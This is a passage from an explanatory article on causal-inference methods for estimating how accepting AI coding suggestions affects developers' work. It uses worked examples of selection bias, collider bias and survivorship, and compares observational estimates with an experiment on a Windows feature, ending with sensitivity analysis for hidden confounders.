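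A third option is to test the treatment rule that follows from the model. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Treatment Personalization in Clinical Trials* (2026) uses an X-Learner with cross-fitting on trial data for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It then makes a doubly robust estimate of how patients would do under a rule that would assign each of them the treatment with the best outcome predicted by the X-Learner's outcome models. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be to estimate the expected quality of work if the software showed suggestions only to people with a positive estimated effect.

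Confidence intervals for individual CATEs are the weakest part of the toolkit. Künzel and colleagues tried two versions of the bootstrap, which re-estimates everything on many resampled copies of the data. None of their 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, apparently because the estimates were biased and the bootstrap did not account for the bias. They then removed overlap by putting everyone aged 30 to 40 in the control group. The intervals for that age group should have become very wide, but they became narrower and contained the true effect less often. A log in which experienced developers never accept a certain kind of suggestion could produce the same false precision.

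Imai's group comparisons were designed for randomised experiments, where a difference in means within each group is enough to estimate the effect. With usage logs, the analyst would instead have to average something like Kennedy's pseudo-outcome in each group, so the check would depend on the same assumptions as the model being checked.

### Use on real logs, and the assumption behind all of it

No published study appears to apply the X-Learner to a log of accepted and rejected AI suggestions, and recent studies of AI usage data use other methods. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* compares the later output of engineers who were using a new tool in one week of January 2026 with a forecast based on their own past and on engineers who never used the tool. Heilman and colleagues use week-by-week comparisons that remove any stable difference in skill or role between engineers.

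The nearest application is in education. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, use an X-Learner and survey data on American high school students to estimate how advanced mathematics courses affect enrolment in four-year colleges. They chose it because it was designed for groups of unequal size and does not divide by propensity scores near zero. They find that the students least likely to go to college benefit most. Students were not randomly assigned to these courses, just as developers are not randomly assigned to accept suggestions. But choosing a course is one large decision, while a developer may accept or reject dozens of suggestions in a day, each affecting the next.

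An analyst who applies the X-Learner to a usage log will also have to decide how to handle suggestions that developers accept and then rewrite. *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects* (Acharki, Lugo and colleagues, 2022) extends the X-Learner to any number of treatments, so an analyst could compare suggestions accepted unchanged and suggestions accepted and rewritten separately against rejected ones. The R-Learner is harder to extend because, with several treatments, its loss has no unique solution unless the analyst adds a penalty. But developers rewrite a suggestion only after accepting it, and whether they do so partly reflects how good the suggestion turned out to be.

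Every method in this section assumes unconfoundedness, including the doubly robust DR-Learner. Double robustness protects against a poor model of the recorded characteristics, but not against characteristics missing from the log. Suppose the three accepted suggestions in the example all came up on easy tasks, which would have scored 65, 85 and 75 even if the suggestions had not been accepted. The true effect on those tasks is then zero, but the log is the same, so the X-Learner still estimates effects of 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0, and the R- and DR-Learners still estimate 5.

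## Why accepted and rejected suggestions are not comparable

Developers choose which suggestions to accept, so accepted and rejected cases usually differ before acceptance has any effect. In the example with three easy tasks, that difference made an effect of zero look like a gain of 5 points. Selection can also make a helpful effect look harmful or a harmful effect look helpful, and both can happen in the same log for two kinds of task.

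### An example with both signs wrong

Suppose a company logs 1,000 routine tasks and 1,000 novel ones. Skilled developers do half of each kind and unskilled developers do the other half, but the log has no field for skill. Each task gets a quality score out of 100. Accepting a suggestion raises the score by 5 points on every routine task and lowers it by 5 on every novel one, regardless of the developer's skill.

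| Task | Developer | Cases | Accepted | Score if rejected | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Skilled | 500 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Routine | Unskilled | 500 | 300 | 70 | 75 |
| Novel | Skilled | 500 | 300 | 80 | 75 |
| Novel | Unskilled | 500 | 100 | 50 | 45 |

The pattern of acceptance is invented but plausible. Skilled developers may reject routine suggestions because they can write the code about as fast as they can check it. On novel tasks, they may accept suggestions as a starting point, while unskilled developers may reject them because they can't tell whether the code is any good.

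The analyst knows only the task type, the choice and the score. On routine tasks, the 400 accepted cases average (100 × 95 + 300 × 75) ÷ 400 = 80, and the 600 rejected cases average (400 × 90 + 200 × 70) ÷ 600 = 83.3, so accepting appears to lower the score by 3.3 points. On novel tasks the averages are 67.5 and 60, so accepting appears to raise the score by 7.5 points.

The X-Learner returns the same two estimates. For routine tasks, its outcome models are μ̂₁ = 80 and μ̂₀ = 83.3. The imputed effect is 95 − 83.3 = 11.7 for the 100 skilled acceptances and 75 − 83.3 = −8.3 for the 300 unskilled ones, an average of −3.3. For rejections, it is 80 − 90 = −10 for the 400 skilled cases and 80 − 70 = 10 for the 200 unskilled ones, which also average −3.3. The weight g that combines the two averages therefore makes no difference. The R-Learner and the DR-Learner also return −3.3 and +7.5 when task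 type is the only covariate, so comparing the three would not reveal the confounding by skill.

A company that believed these estimates would tell its developers to reject suggestions on routine tasks and accept them on novel ones. If all the developers complied, the average score would be 70. It would be 75 if they did the opposite, and 72.5 if they rejected every suggestion.

### The bias formula

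A short formula shows where the −3.3 and +7.5 come from. For one type of task, let b be an unskilled developer's score without acceptance, β the number of points that skill adds, and τ the true effect of accepting. Let p₁ be the share of skilled people among the accepted cases and p₀ their share among the rejected ones. Then:

accepted average = b + p₁β + τ

rejected average = b + p₀β

difference = τ + (p₁ − p₀)β

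The last term is the bias: the difference in the share of skilled people, times the effect of skill.

| Task | p₁ | p₀ | β | Bias | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.25 | 0.67 | 20 | −8.3 | +5 | −3.3 |
| Novel | 0.75 | 0.33 | 30 | +12.5 | −5 | +7.5 |

The derivation assumes that accepting has the same effect on skilled and unskilled developers doing the same type of task. If the effect differs, τ becomes the average effect among the accepted cases and the bias term does not change.

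There is no bias if skilled people are equally common in both groups, or if skill makes no difference to the score. Otherwise the bias can be large even when the imbalance is moderate. On routine tasks, where skill adds 20 points to the score, a gap of 25 percentage points in the share of skilled people hides the whole benefit. On novel tasks, a gap of 17 percentage points hides the whole harm. An analyst who has no data on skill can put plausible values into the formula to check whether correcting for the bias would change the sign of an estimate.

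### What repairs the estimate

In this example, recording skill fixes the comparison completely, because the analyst can compare accepted and rejected cases at the same skill level. The comparisons are 95 with 90 and 75 with 70 on routine tasks, and 75 with 80 and 45 with 50 on novel ones, and each gives the true effect. The acceptance rate is 20% or 60% in each of the four combinations of skill and task type, so each has plenty of accepted and rejected cases.

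A larger log does not remove the bias. With 1,000 routine tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on them runs from about −4.5 to −2.2. With a million routine tasks and the same acceptance rates, it runs from −3.37 to −3.30. Both intervals exclude the true value of +5, but the narrower one would probably persuade more people.

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of skill can leave much of the bias in place. Suppose the company uses job titles to sort its developers into skilled and unskilled, and the label is right for 80% of cases in each cell. On routine tasks, the estimates are then −1.3 for people labelled skilled and −0.1 for people labelled unskilled. Both still have the wrong sign. If the labels are right 90% of the time, the estimates are +1.1 and +2.1, which have the right sign but are less than half the true size.

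Real logs may not even contain users' job titles. Jiang and colleagues note that a developer's experience in the company may influence acceptance, but they leave this question to future work because their industrial log did not record experience. A company could often get better information about its developers by linking the log to its own records, such as code review results from before the assistant was introduced.

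### Where the differences come from

Skill is one of several differences between accepted and rejected cases. According to the bias formula, a difference makes the estimate too high if it means the accepted cases would have gone better than the rejected ones even without acceptance, and too low if it means they would have gone worse. The table uses quality as the outcome.

| Source of selection | Direction of bias | Can a log record it? |
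|---|---|---|
| Skill | Down if less skilled people accept more, up if skilled people do | Tenure and job level, but rarely skill at the task in hand |
| Task difficulty | Up if people accept on easy tasks, down if they accept when stuck | Partly, through task type and code complexity |
| Suggestion quality | Up, if the estimate is meant to apply to all suggestions | The text, but not whether it matches the developer's intention |
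| Time pressure | Down if hurried people accept more | Seldom; deadlines are usually in another system |
| Trust | None by itself | Past acceptance rate, as a rough sign |
| Model version | Either way, depending on what else changed over time | Yes |
| Who stays a user | Usually up | Departures, but not the reasons for them |

For skill, the direction of the bias may depend on the kind of assistant. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools three field experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, on an assistant that completes code as they type. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it. DX, a company that measures software teams, summarizes three Copilot experiments in *Copilot's impact on productivity* and reports that longer-serving developers were 4.3% less likely to accept Copilot's suggestions. Comparing accepted with rejected completions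 would therefore tend to make this kind of assistant look worse than it is.

Coding agents seem to reverse this pattern. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarises a University of Chicago study by Suproteem Sarkar of developers using Cursor. For each standard deviation of additional experience, developers accepted agent-written code at a 6% higher rate. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), experienced developers also more often asked the agent to plan or explain instead of writing code, so experienced and less experienced developers were not accepting or rejecting the same kind of work. Both accounts are second-hand. But if the pattern is right, a company that moves from completions to agents could see its estimated effect of acceptance rise because different people are accepting, even if the true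 effect is unchanged.

The bias from task difficulty can also go either way. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a model that predicts acceptance without seeing any code, using only signals such as typing speed, pauses and menu commands. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model ranks the accepted one higher about 73% of the time. Developers who were often using help functions and automatic fixes tended to reject suggestions, perhaps because the task was hard. Developers who were typing fast without pausing also tended to reject them, perhaps because the work was going well. Rejections on hard tasks make accepting look better than it is, and rejections during smooth work make it look worse, so the net direction of the bias is unknown without a measure of how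 the task was going.

Some tasks never appear in usage logs. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings from the coding-agent transcripts of seven technical staff. The transcripts exclude the work those people did without AI, and METR concludes that its estimate probably overstates the total gain. If staff give an agent the tasks they expect it to do well, the time saved on those tasks is a poor guide to how much time it would save on others.

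Unlike skill and difficulty, suggestion quality affects the score mainly when the developer accepts the suggestion. A rejected suggestion has little influence beyond any ideas she picks up from it. Quality therefore need not bias the estimated effect of accepting the suggestions that people accepted. But that estimate overstates the effect of accepting every suggestion, because the rejected ones were worse. In practice, good suggestions also tend to appear on easy tasks, because assistants write routine code better than unusual code. Accepted suggestions then tend to come from easier tasks, which does bias the estimate.

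Time pressure can make accepting suggestions look harmful for one outcome and helpful for another. A developer with a deadline in an hour may accept a suggestion without reading it, and her work that afternoon may be poor with or without the assistant. In the log, accepting would then be associated with lower quality, and also with faster work because she would have hurried anyway.

A developer's trust in the assistant biases the comparison only when it goes along with something else that affects performance or skill, such as inexperience. If two equally skilled developers do the same tasks and one accepts more suggestions simply because she trusts the assistant more, her extra acceptances are close to a natural experiment. Past acceptance rate is the usual proxy for trust, but it also depends on how good the earlier suggestions were and what the developer was working on.

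Model version is the easiest item to record, though companies do not always share it. Jiang and colleagues used the editor version as a proxy because their industry partner kept the model version confidential. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older editor versions. The company attributed this to programming libraries having changed while the model had learned from older code. If developers also became more practised over the same months, rejections would come disproportionately from the later period, and accepting would look worse than it was.

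### The software selects too

The assistant controls which suggestions appear, and when, before the developer makes any choice. Al Awad and colleagues used their acceptance model to filter requests for suggestions in a coding assistant at a research centre. The filter suppressed 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 34.2% of the remaining suggestions, compared with 18.4% before the filter. Logs from before and after the filter was added therefore cover different sets of moments.

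The filter probably does not explain the whole change. It can only remove suggestions, so if developers had behaved as before, acceptances per request would have stayed the same or fallen. Instead, acceptances per request rose from 18.4% to 22.2% (486 acceptances in 2,190 requests). Developers may have paid more attention once the assistant interrupted them less, or their tasks or familiarity with the tool may have changed. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compared one period with the next without randomising, and only nine developers used the assistant enough to be counted.

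Timing also affects whether developers accept a suggestion. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) changed only how long the assistant waited before showing a suggestion, in a deployment with nine regular users. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with fixed delays of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and 18.6% with delays that adapted to recent acceptances. The phases ran one after another, so other changes may also have contributed.

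In the phase without delays, developers dismissed 8.3% of all suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read them, and the log records these as rejections. Rejected suggestions are therefore as mixed a group as accepted ones, since developers read some and judged them unhelpful but typed past others without reading them. An unread rejection takes almost no time and gives the developer no ideas, so it is closer to having seen no suggestion. As the delays got longer, unread rejections nearly disappeared, which changed the baseline for measuring the effect of accepting.

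### When acceptance is easy to predict

The natural way to address selection bias is to record more about each case. Jiang and colleagues recorded more than 50 candidate features describing the developer, the project and the moment, and kept those that differed more than trivially between accepted and rejected suggestions.

Most of the surviving features describe the developer or the project. Accepted suggestions went to developers who had accepted more in the past and had gone longer between suggestions. They appeared in projects where acceptance was common, and with less code before the cursor, which Jiang and colleagues link to the early stages of a new file or feature. Of the features describing the moment of the suggestion, only the editor version made a clear difference, while the suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code did not.

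If accepted suggestions cluster in young projects and rejected ones in mature projects, comparing them partly means comparing starting a file with changing an old one. This makes the effect of accepting a suggestion hard to isolate. Controlling for the amount of existing code helps only if both kinds of project contain accepted and rejected suggestions.

Overlap between accepted and rejected suggestions is doubtful, because Jiang and colleagues' model classified them with 92.2% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each. Removing the editor version from the model's inputs lowered that accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, and removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by 3.9.

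Jiang and colleagues built the balanced set by keeping every accepted suggestion and discarding most of the rejected ones, which makes overlap look better than it is. Their reported error rates imply that developers accepted roughly one suggestion in ten in the full test set, so a suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance in the balanced set had a real chance of about 10%. An analyst who estimated propensity scores on the balanced data without correcting for the discarded suggestions would badly overestimate most of them.

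In the full test set of 13,248 suggestions, the model's accuracy was 97.3%. Always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, so the accuracy figure makes the model look better than it is. A more useful figure for overlap is that developers rejected 98.6% of the suggestions the model expected them to reject, which leaves fewer than 200 acceptances among about 12,000 suggestions. Any estimate of the effect of accepting in that group depends on those few acceptances, and they may be unusual. A developer who accepts a kind of suggestion that similar developers almost always reject may have had a reason the log doesn't show, such as an unusually good match or an approaching deadline.

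The X-Learner suits a shortage of acceptances, but it has no protection against the accepted cases being peculiar.

Good overlap does not guarantee a correct estimate either. In the routine and novel example, the propensity score given task type is 0.4 for every case, so overlap is about as good as it can be, yet both estimated effects have the wrong sign. The log lacked the field that predicted acceptance, so acceptance looked unpredictable.

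An analyst should therefore check whether each field affects the outcome, not only whether it predicts acceptance. Task complexity belongs in the model because complex tasks score lower. A field that can affect the work only by changing acceptance, such as the suggestion's randomly chosen screen position, is better left out. Including it would make the remaining differences in acceptance depend more on factors missing from the log, which could increase the bias from those factors.

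### Who stays a user

Selection also happens over months, as people sign up for an assistant and some stop using it. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week of February 2026. Claude judged from each conversation whether it had succeeded.

Long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic next compared users within the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company. The gap fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

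Anthropic describes the result as consistent with learning by doing, in which people get better at getting what they want from Claude as they use it. It also gives two other possible explanations. Early adopters may be more technical people who would have done well from their first day. The data also leave out anyone who signed up a year ago and then stopped, so the long-standing users may be those whose work happens to suit Claude. Anthropic says the controls rule out simple versions of this argument, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks.

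That reply accounts for differences between tasks better than differences between people. Suppose 100 people sign up and none of them improves. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so the group's average starts at 70%. After six months, 35 of the more successful 50 are still users but only 15 of the others, because poor results put people off. If everyone has the same number of conversations, those who remain succeed 74% of the time. This 4-point gap is as large as the one Anthropic found, even though nobody learned anything, and it would appear even if everyone brought identical tasks.

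Anthropic reports that more casual users began signing up around February, and that 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Controlling for task and type of use adjusts for some of this difference, but casual users may also put less effort into the same task.

Following the same people over time would control for fixed differences between them, such as technical background. Dropout could still bias the results if people who were not improving were the most likely to leave. Anthropic expects later data to better separate learning from these other explanations. Controlled studies can lose people in a similar way. For example, developers who would not work without AI declined to join METR's experiment.

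Abandonment within a single session has a similar effect on a log. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and uses Claude's ratings of how expert each user seems at the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An organisation that scores only finished work would leave out many of the novices' failures, so acceptance would look more useful to novices than it was.

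### Controlling for what acceptance changed

It is a mistake to control for fields that accepting a suggestion has changed, such as how much the developer later edited the code.

Controlling for something that accepting a suggestion changes removes part of the effect of accepting it. The Microsoft study by Heilman and colleagues left out a benefit this way by holding hours of work equal, but such a control can also leave out extra work that acceptance causes. If accepting a suggestion saves 5 minutes of writing but adds 2 minutes of editing, an analyst who compares cases with equal editing time will report a saving of 5 minutes instead of 3.

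The control can also create bias where there was none. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a developer accepts a suggestion, and accepting has no effect on the score. Skilled developers score 90 and unskilled ones 70, and the accepted and rejected groups each contain 100 cases from skilled developers and 100 from unskilled ones. Both groups average 80, so the simple comparison correctly gives an effect of zero.

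Now suppose 20% of developers edit their code again later in the day, except that skilled developers who accepted a suggestion go back to it 60% of the time. An analyst who splits the cases by later editing finds this:

| Later editing | Accepted cases | Rejected cases | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 60 skilled, 20 unskilled; average 85 | 20 skilled, 20 unskilled; average 80 | +5 |
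| Not edited | 40 skilled, 80 unskilled; average 76.7 | 80 skilled, 80 unskilled; average 80 | −3.3 |

Accepting has no effect in either row, even though suggestions appear to help people who revise them and harm people who don't. A manager who saw these results might well order more revising. The apparent effects arise because the split left a larger share of skilled people among the accepted cases than among the rejected ones in the first row, and a smaller share in the second. The bias formula gives these effects as (0.75 − 0.5) × 20 = 5 and (0.33 − 0.5) × 20 = −3.3. Statisticians call later editing a collider because acceptance and skill both influence it. The coin flip had made the accepted and rejected groups comparable, but controlling for later editing made them differ in skill.

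The same objection applies to some fields that seem to measure how well a suggestion matches the developer's intention. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the similarity between the suggestion and the code the developer eventually wrote was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance. When a developer accepts a suggestion without editing it, the two are identical by definition. Controlling for this similarity would therefore mean comparing acceptances with the rare rejections after which the developer typed nearly the same code.

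Experience may also teach people which tasks to give Claude and which model to choose for them. Anthropic's comparison of long-standing and newer users leaves out that part of the learning because it compares users within the same task and model. This could make its estimates of 3 and 4 points too low, while the departure of unsuccessful users could make them too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

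Skill ratings taken from the session have a related weakness. In the study of Claude Code, sessions rated novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher, even among similar tasks. But Claude based the rating partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so some of the gap may reflect how the session went rather than what the user already knew. A rating based on the user's earlier work would avoid this problem.

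The variables that are safe to control for are those whose values were fixed before the treatment. When estimating the effect of accepting a suggestion, these include the task, the preceding code and the suggestion itself. When estimating the effect of having the assistant, the suggestion is not a safe control, because it exists only if the developer has the tool. A developer's past acceptance rate is harder to classify. It was fixed before the current suggestion appeared, so it can help explain her choice, but it also results from earlier acceptances, which may have changed how well she works. An analysis of one choice at a time cannot treat the rate as both a control for the current choice and a result of earlier ones.

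## How estimates from software logs compare with experiments

Analysts cannot tell from a log alone how much selection bias remains after they adjust for everything it records. They can measure it if they also have an experiment on the same treatment, run while other people were choosing that treatment for themselves. In December 2022, Microsoft ran such an experiment on a new Windows feature while other users could choose the feature themselves. Young and Dillon used the data to test most of the methods described above, in an analysis they revised in October 2026. Careful adjustment reproduced the experimental result almost exactly for one outcome but barely improved on a raw comparison for the other.

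### A Windows feature released in two ways

The feature had been available for some months to anyone who switched it on in the settings. Users had done so on 4.5% of the 445,286 devices in the observational sample. For the experiment, Microsoft took 435,170 similar devices whose users had not switched the feature on, turned it on for a random 2.6% of them for two weeks, and withheld the option from the rest.

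People who opted in were heavier users, whose devices ran for about 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others. Heavy use can affect a device's performance with or without a new feature. Young and Dillon look at two outcomes. One is a continuous measure of general performance, which the feature was not designed to change, and the other is a yes-or-no measure that it was designed to change. Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature or the outcomes are, and a higher value is not necessarily better.

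In the observational data, devices with the feature scored 1.21 higher on the general outcome than devices without it. The effect measured in the experiment was 0.21, so the raw comparison overstated it by a factor of nearly six. The best adjusted estimate from the observational data was also 0.21.

This agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.32 for the observational estimate and from 0.06 to 0.36 for the experimental one.

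The experimental figure also depends on adjustment. Across the whole experiment, the raw difference between devices with and without the feature was 0.43, and adjusting for recorded characteristics halved it. Adjustment should change very little in a large randomised experiment. Devices with the feature were also used for about three hours longer than the others, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 45 minutes in groups of this size. The feature may have increased use, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because the group with the feature also contained fewer devices with a history of light use (11.5% against 15.2%). Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced by the usual rule of thumb, and the differences are small compared with those in the observational data. Even so, the experimental benchmark relies on some of the same recorded fields as the observational estimate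 it is meant to check.

### Trimming, tuning and averaging

Young and Dillon got their matching estimate only after three preparatory steps, and they report what happens when an analyst skips each one.

The first step was trimming, which means dropping devices with propensity scores too close to 0 or 1. The cutoffs, 0.026 and 0.974, were calculated to give the most precise estimate. Since few people opted in, almost all the dropped devices were at the low end. Trimming removed 33% of the devices without the feature and 8% of those with it. Because no remaining score is below 0.026, methods that divide by the propensity score count each device at most about 38 times.

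Trimming alone cut the raw difference from 1.21 to 0.55. After trimming, all five methods that Young and Dillon tried, including ordinary linear regression, had confidence intervals containing the experimental result. Without trimming, all five estimates were somewhat too high, and only the doubly robust estimator's interval contained the experimental result. Young and Dillon trimmed the experimental sample with the same propensity model to keep the comparison fair.

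The second step was tuning the settings of the flexible prediction models, such as how many times a decision tree may split. The analyst tries many combinations and keeps the one that predicts best on data the model has not seen. Tuned boosted trees explained about 13% of the variation in the general outcome, compared with about 10% for linear regression, 6% for a random forest with default settings, and 3% to 4% for a neural network with little tuning. The neural network's propensity scores were no better than guessing.

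The better the models predicted, the closer the doubly robust estimate usually came to the experimental result, and the worst models did no better than the raw comparison. The default random forest produced an estimate of −55, with a standard error of 84, when the experimental result was 0.21. Its propensity scores were so unstable that a few devices received enormous weights. An analyst who runs an X-Learner or a DR-Learner on a usage log with default settings may get a worse estimate than linear regression would give. The analyst can catch this mistake without an experiment by checking the models' predictions on held-out data.

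Finally, Young and Dillon trained 50 versions of each prediction model and averaged the predictions to reduce random variation between runs. Tuning and cross-fitting both split the data at random, so two runs of the same analysis give slightly different answers. Averaging mattered least of the three steps, since this variation was much smaller than the standard error.

### The outcome that adjustment could not fix

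The same procedure failed on the outcome the feature was designed to change. That outcome occurred on nearly 99% of devices without the feature. On devices with the feature, it occurred on 60% in the experiment but 45% in the observational data. After trimming and adjustment, the estimated fall was 43 percentage points in the experiment and 54 in the best observational estimate, and all five methods erred by a similar amount.

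Young and Dillon think at least one confounder is missing. The recorded characteristics, which include usage, type of user and hardware, are a standard set that Microsoft's product team uses in many analyses. They plausibly cover the main influences on general performance but may miss whatever drives this particular outcome. Among devices with the feature, the model predicted the outcome only slightly better than chance. Given one device that had the outcome and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

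The two groups may also have received different treatments. Users in the observational sample had turned the feature on themselves, some perhaps months earlier, whereas Microsoft turned it on for two weeks on the devices in the experiment. If the effect grows with time, or is larger for people who want the feature, the estimate of 54 points could be about right for people who opted in but wrong for everyone else. The experiment cannot test this because it excluded people who had already opted in. An organisation would face the same ambiguity if it compared developers who chose to accept suggestions with developers whose software inserted them automatically.

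### Ranking groups without knowing the size of their effects

Even if a company's estimate of the average effect is wrong, it may still learn who gains more than others. Young and Dillon fitted S-, T-, X-, DR- and R-Learners to both samples and checked whether each predicted the doubly robust pseudo-outcome (the quantity that the DR-Learner models) better than a constant effect would. For the general outcome, none of the learners did better in either sample, so there were no detectable differences between devices to rank. For the targeted outcome, Young and Dillon found modest differences in both samples.

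Young and Dillon then combined the learners, giving more weight to those that performed well. In the experimental sample, they used a small decision tree to group the devices by a hardware characteristic, total use and manufacturer. The effects estimated from the observational data ranked these groups in the same order as the experimental estimates. A tree built from the observational data alone split on most of the same characteristics, so the ranking did not depend on having the experimental results first.

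The estimated effect sizes were wrong in every group. The table shows the fall in the targeted outcome, in percentage points, for the two groups at the extremes.

| Group | Experiment | Observational data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | 46 | 56.1 | 10.1 |
| Smallest fall | 22.6 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| Difference between them | 23.4 | 14.7 | −8.7 |

The observational data overstated the effect by about a fifth in the first group and by more than four fifths in the second. They also made the two groups look more alike than they were.

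The last row shows why the estimated ranking was correct. In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) write an estimated score as the true effect plus bias plus noise. Apart from noise, the estimates rank two groups correctly unless their biases differ in the opposite direction by at least as much as their true effects. Here the true effects differed by 23.4 points and the biases by 8.7 in the opposite direction, so the estimates differed by 14.7. If the biases had differed by 30 points in that direction, the order would have been reversed.

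A ranking can therefore be correct despite a large bias if the bias is about the same in every group, but even a moderate bias can make it wrong if selection differs between groups. In the earlier example of routine and novel tasks, the true effects were 10 points apart and the biases were 21 points apart in the other direction, which reversed the estimated order. Usage logs could easily have this problem, because less experienced developers seem more likely to accept code completions and experienced ones more likely to accept the work of coding agents. The correct ranking in the Windows data is one result for one outcome, and it does not show that rankings from other logs will be correct.

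Bias can also improve a ranking. If groups with larger effects also have larger upward bias, their scores are further apart, and noise is less likely to put them in the wrong order. Fernández-Loría and Loría use this to argue that a simple prediction closely related to the effect may rank people better than a noisy estimate of the effect. In advertising, for example, the people most likely to buy anyway are often the most easily persuaded. They assume that the treatment seldom does harm, which is doubtful when the treatment is accepting AI suggestions. It is also hard to know without an experiment how closely the prediction tracks the effect.

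*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) treats estimating the size of effects, classifying them and ranking them as separate tasks. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose accepting suggestions slows one group of developers by 2 minutes per task and saves two other groups 1 and 4 minutes, and selection adds 3 minutes to every estimated saving. The estimated savings are then 1, 4 and 7 minutes. A company with enough licences for only one group would correctly choose the third. But a company deciding whether any group should stop accepting suggestions would wrongly conclude that none should.

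### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Most organisations will have no experiment to compare with. They can still use sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a bound that works with flexible machine-learning models:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

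- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden confounder would explain, after the treatment and the recorded characteristics have explained what they can.
- C_D² is the relative gain in precision from using the confounder to predict who gets the treatment.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors that leaving out the confounder causes in the outcome model and in the treatment weights. If the two are unrelated, there is no bias, however strong the confounder.
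- S is a scaling factor that the analyst can calculate from the data.

S grows with the unexplained variation in the outcome and as propensity scores approach 0 or 1. Adding a field that predicts the outcome therefore reduces the possible hidden bias, while adding one that predicts only acceptance increases it, which is another reason to keep fields of the second kind out of the model.

The robustness value summarizes the bound as the smallest share of the remaining variation that a confounder would have to explain, in both the treatment and the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero. Young and Dillon calculated it for both Windows outcomes with ρ set to 0.5. They consider this setting cautious because ρ was far lower for the recorded characteristics that mattered most.

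| | General outcome | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best observational estimate | 0.21 | fall of 54 points |
| Experiment | 0.21 | fall of 43 points |
| Size of the true effect, in standard deviations | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |

By this measure the correct estimate looks fragile and the biased one looks almost unshakeable.

The main reason is the size of the effects. About 87% of the variation in the general outcome remains unexplained, and a confounder would need to account for only a small part of it to cancel an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations. The published figures imply that S is about 31 for this outcome, so a confounder that explains 1.31% on both sides could cause a bias of up to 0.5 × 0.0131 × 31, or about 0.2, which is enough to account for the whole estimate. The effect on the targeted outcome is so large that no plausible confounder could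 reduce it to zero. The true effect isn't zero, so the test was correct, but it checks only whether an effect exists, and an estimate can pass easily and still be wrong by 11 points.

Analysts usually judge a robustness value against the characteristics they have recorded. They remove one from the analysis, measure how much it mattered, and ask whether a hidden confounder could be as strong. In the Windows data, the strongest recorded characteristic was total device use, which accounted for about 2.3% on the outcome side and 1.3% on the treatment side. With ρ at 0.5, a hidden confounder of that strength could shift the general estimate by about 0.27, enough to change its sign. With ρ at about 0.10, the value for device use, the shift would be only about 0.06. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ρ, which analysts cannot observe for a hidden confounder.

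For the targeted outcome, a confounder as strong as the same benchmark would move the estimate by only about one point. The actual error was 11 points, so if a missing confounder caused it, that confounder was much stronger than the benchmark suggests. Young and Dillon therefore recommend also checking how well the recorded characteristics predict the outcome, and testing the estimate against values other than zero. For example, a company might ask how strong a confounder would have to be to bring the estimated value of the time saved below the cost of a licence.

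Another approach is to name a specific missing factor and estimate its strength from what is known about it. Chernozhukov and colleagues do this for American 401(k) plans, which let employees save for retirement through their employer. People eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people who were not, and adjusting for income, age and other characteristics reduced the difference to about $9,000. The robustness value, allowing for sampling error, was 5.4%. They worried about one missing factor, the kind of firm a person works for, because many employers add their own contributions to a plan. They assumed a worst case in which the employer made the largest matching contribution, 5% of income, for three years. This put the factor's strength at about 4% for assets, and similar reasoning put it at about 3% for eligibility. A factor this strong could bias the estimate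 by at most $4,196, and the lower confidence limit for the effect stayed above zero, at $2,497.

The estimated effects for four income groups ranged from about $4,000 to almost $18,000. The bounds on these effects were mostly positive but extended slightly below zero for the second-lowest group. An analyst of a usage log could reason the same way about deadlines, using data from another system to see how much they vary and how much they seem to affect the work.

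### Bounds on the effect for one kind of case

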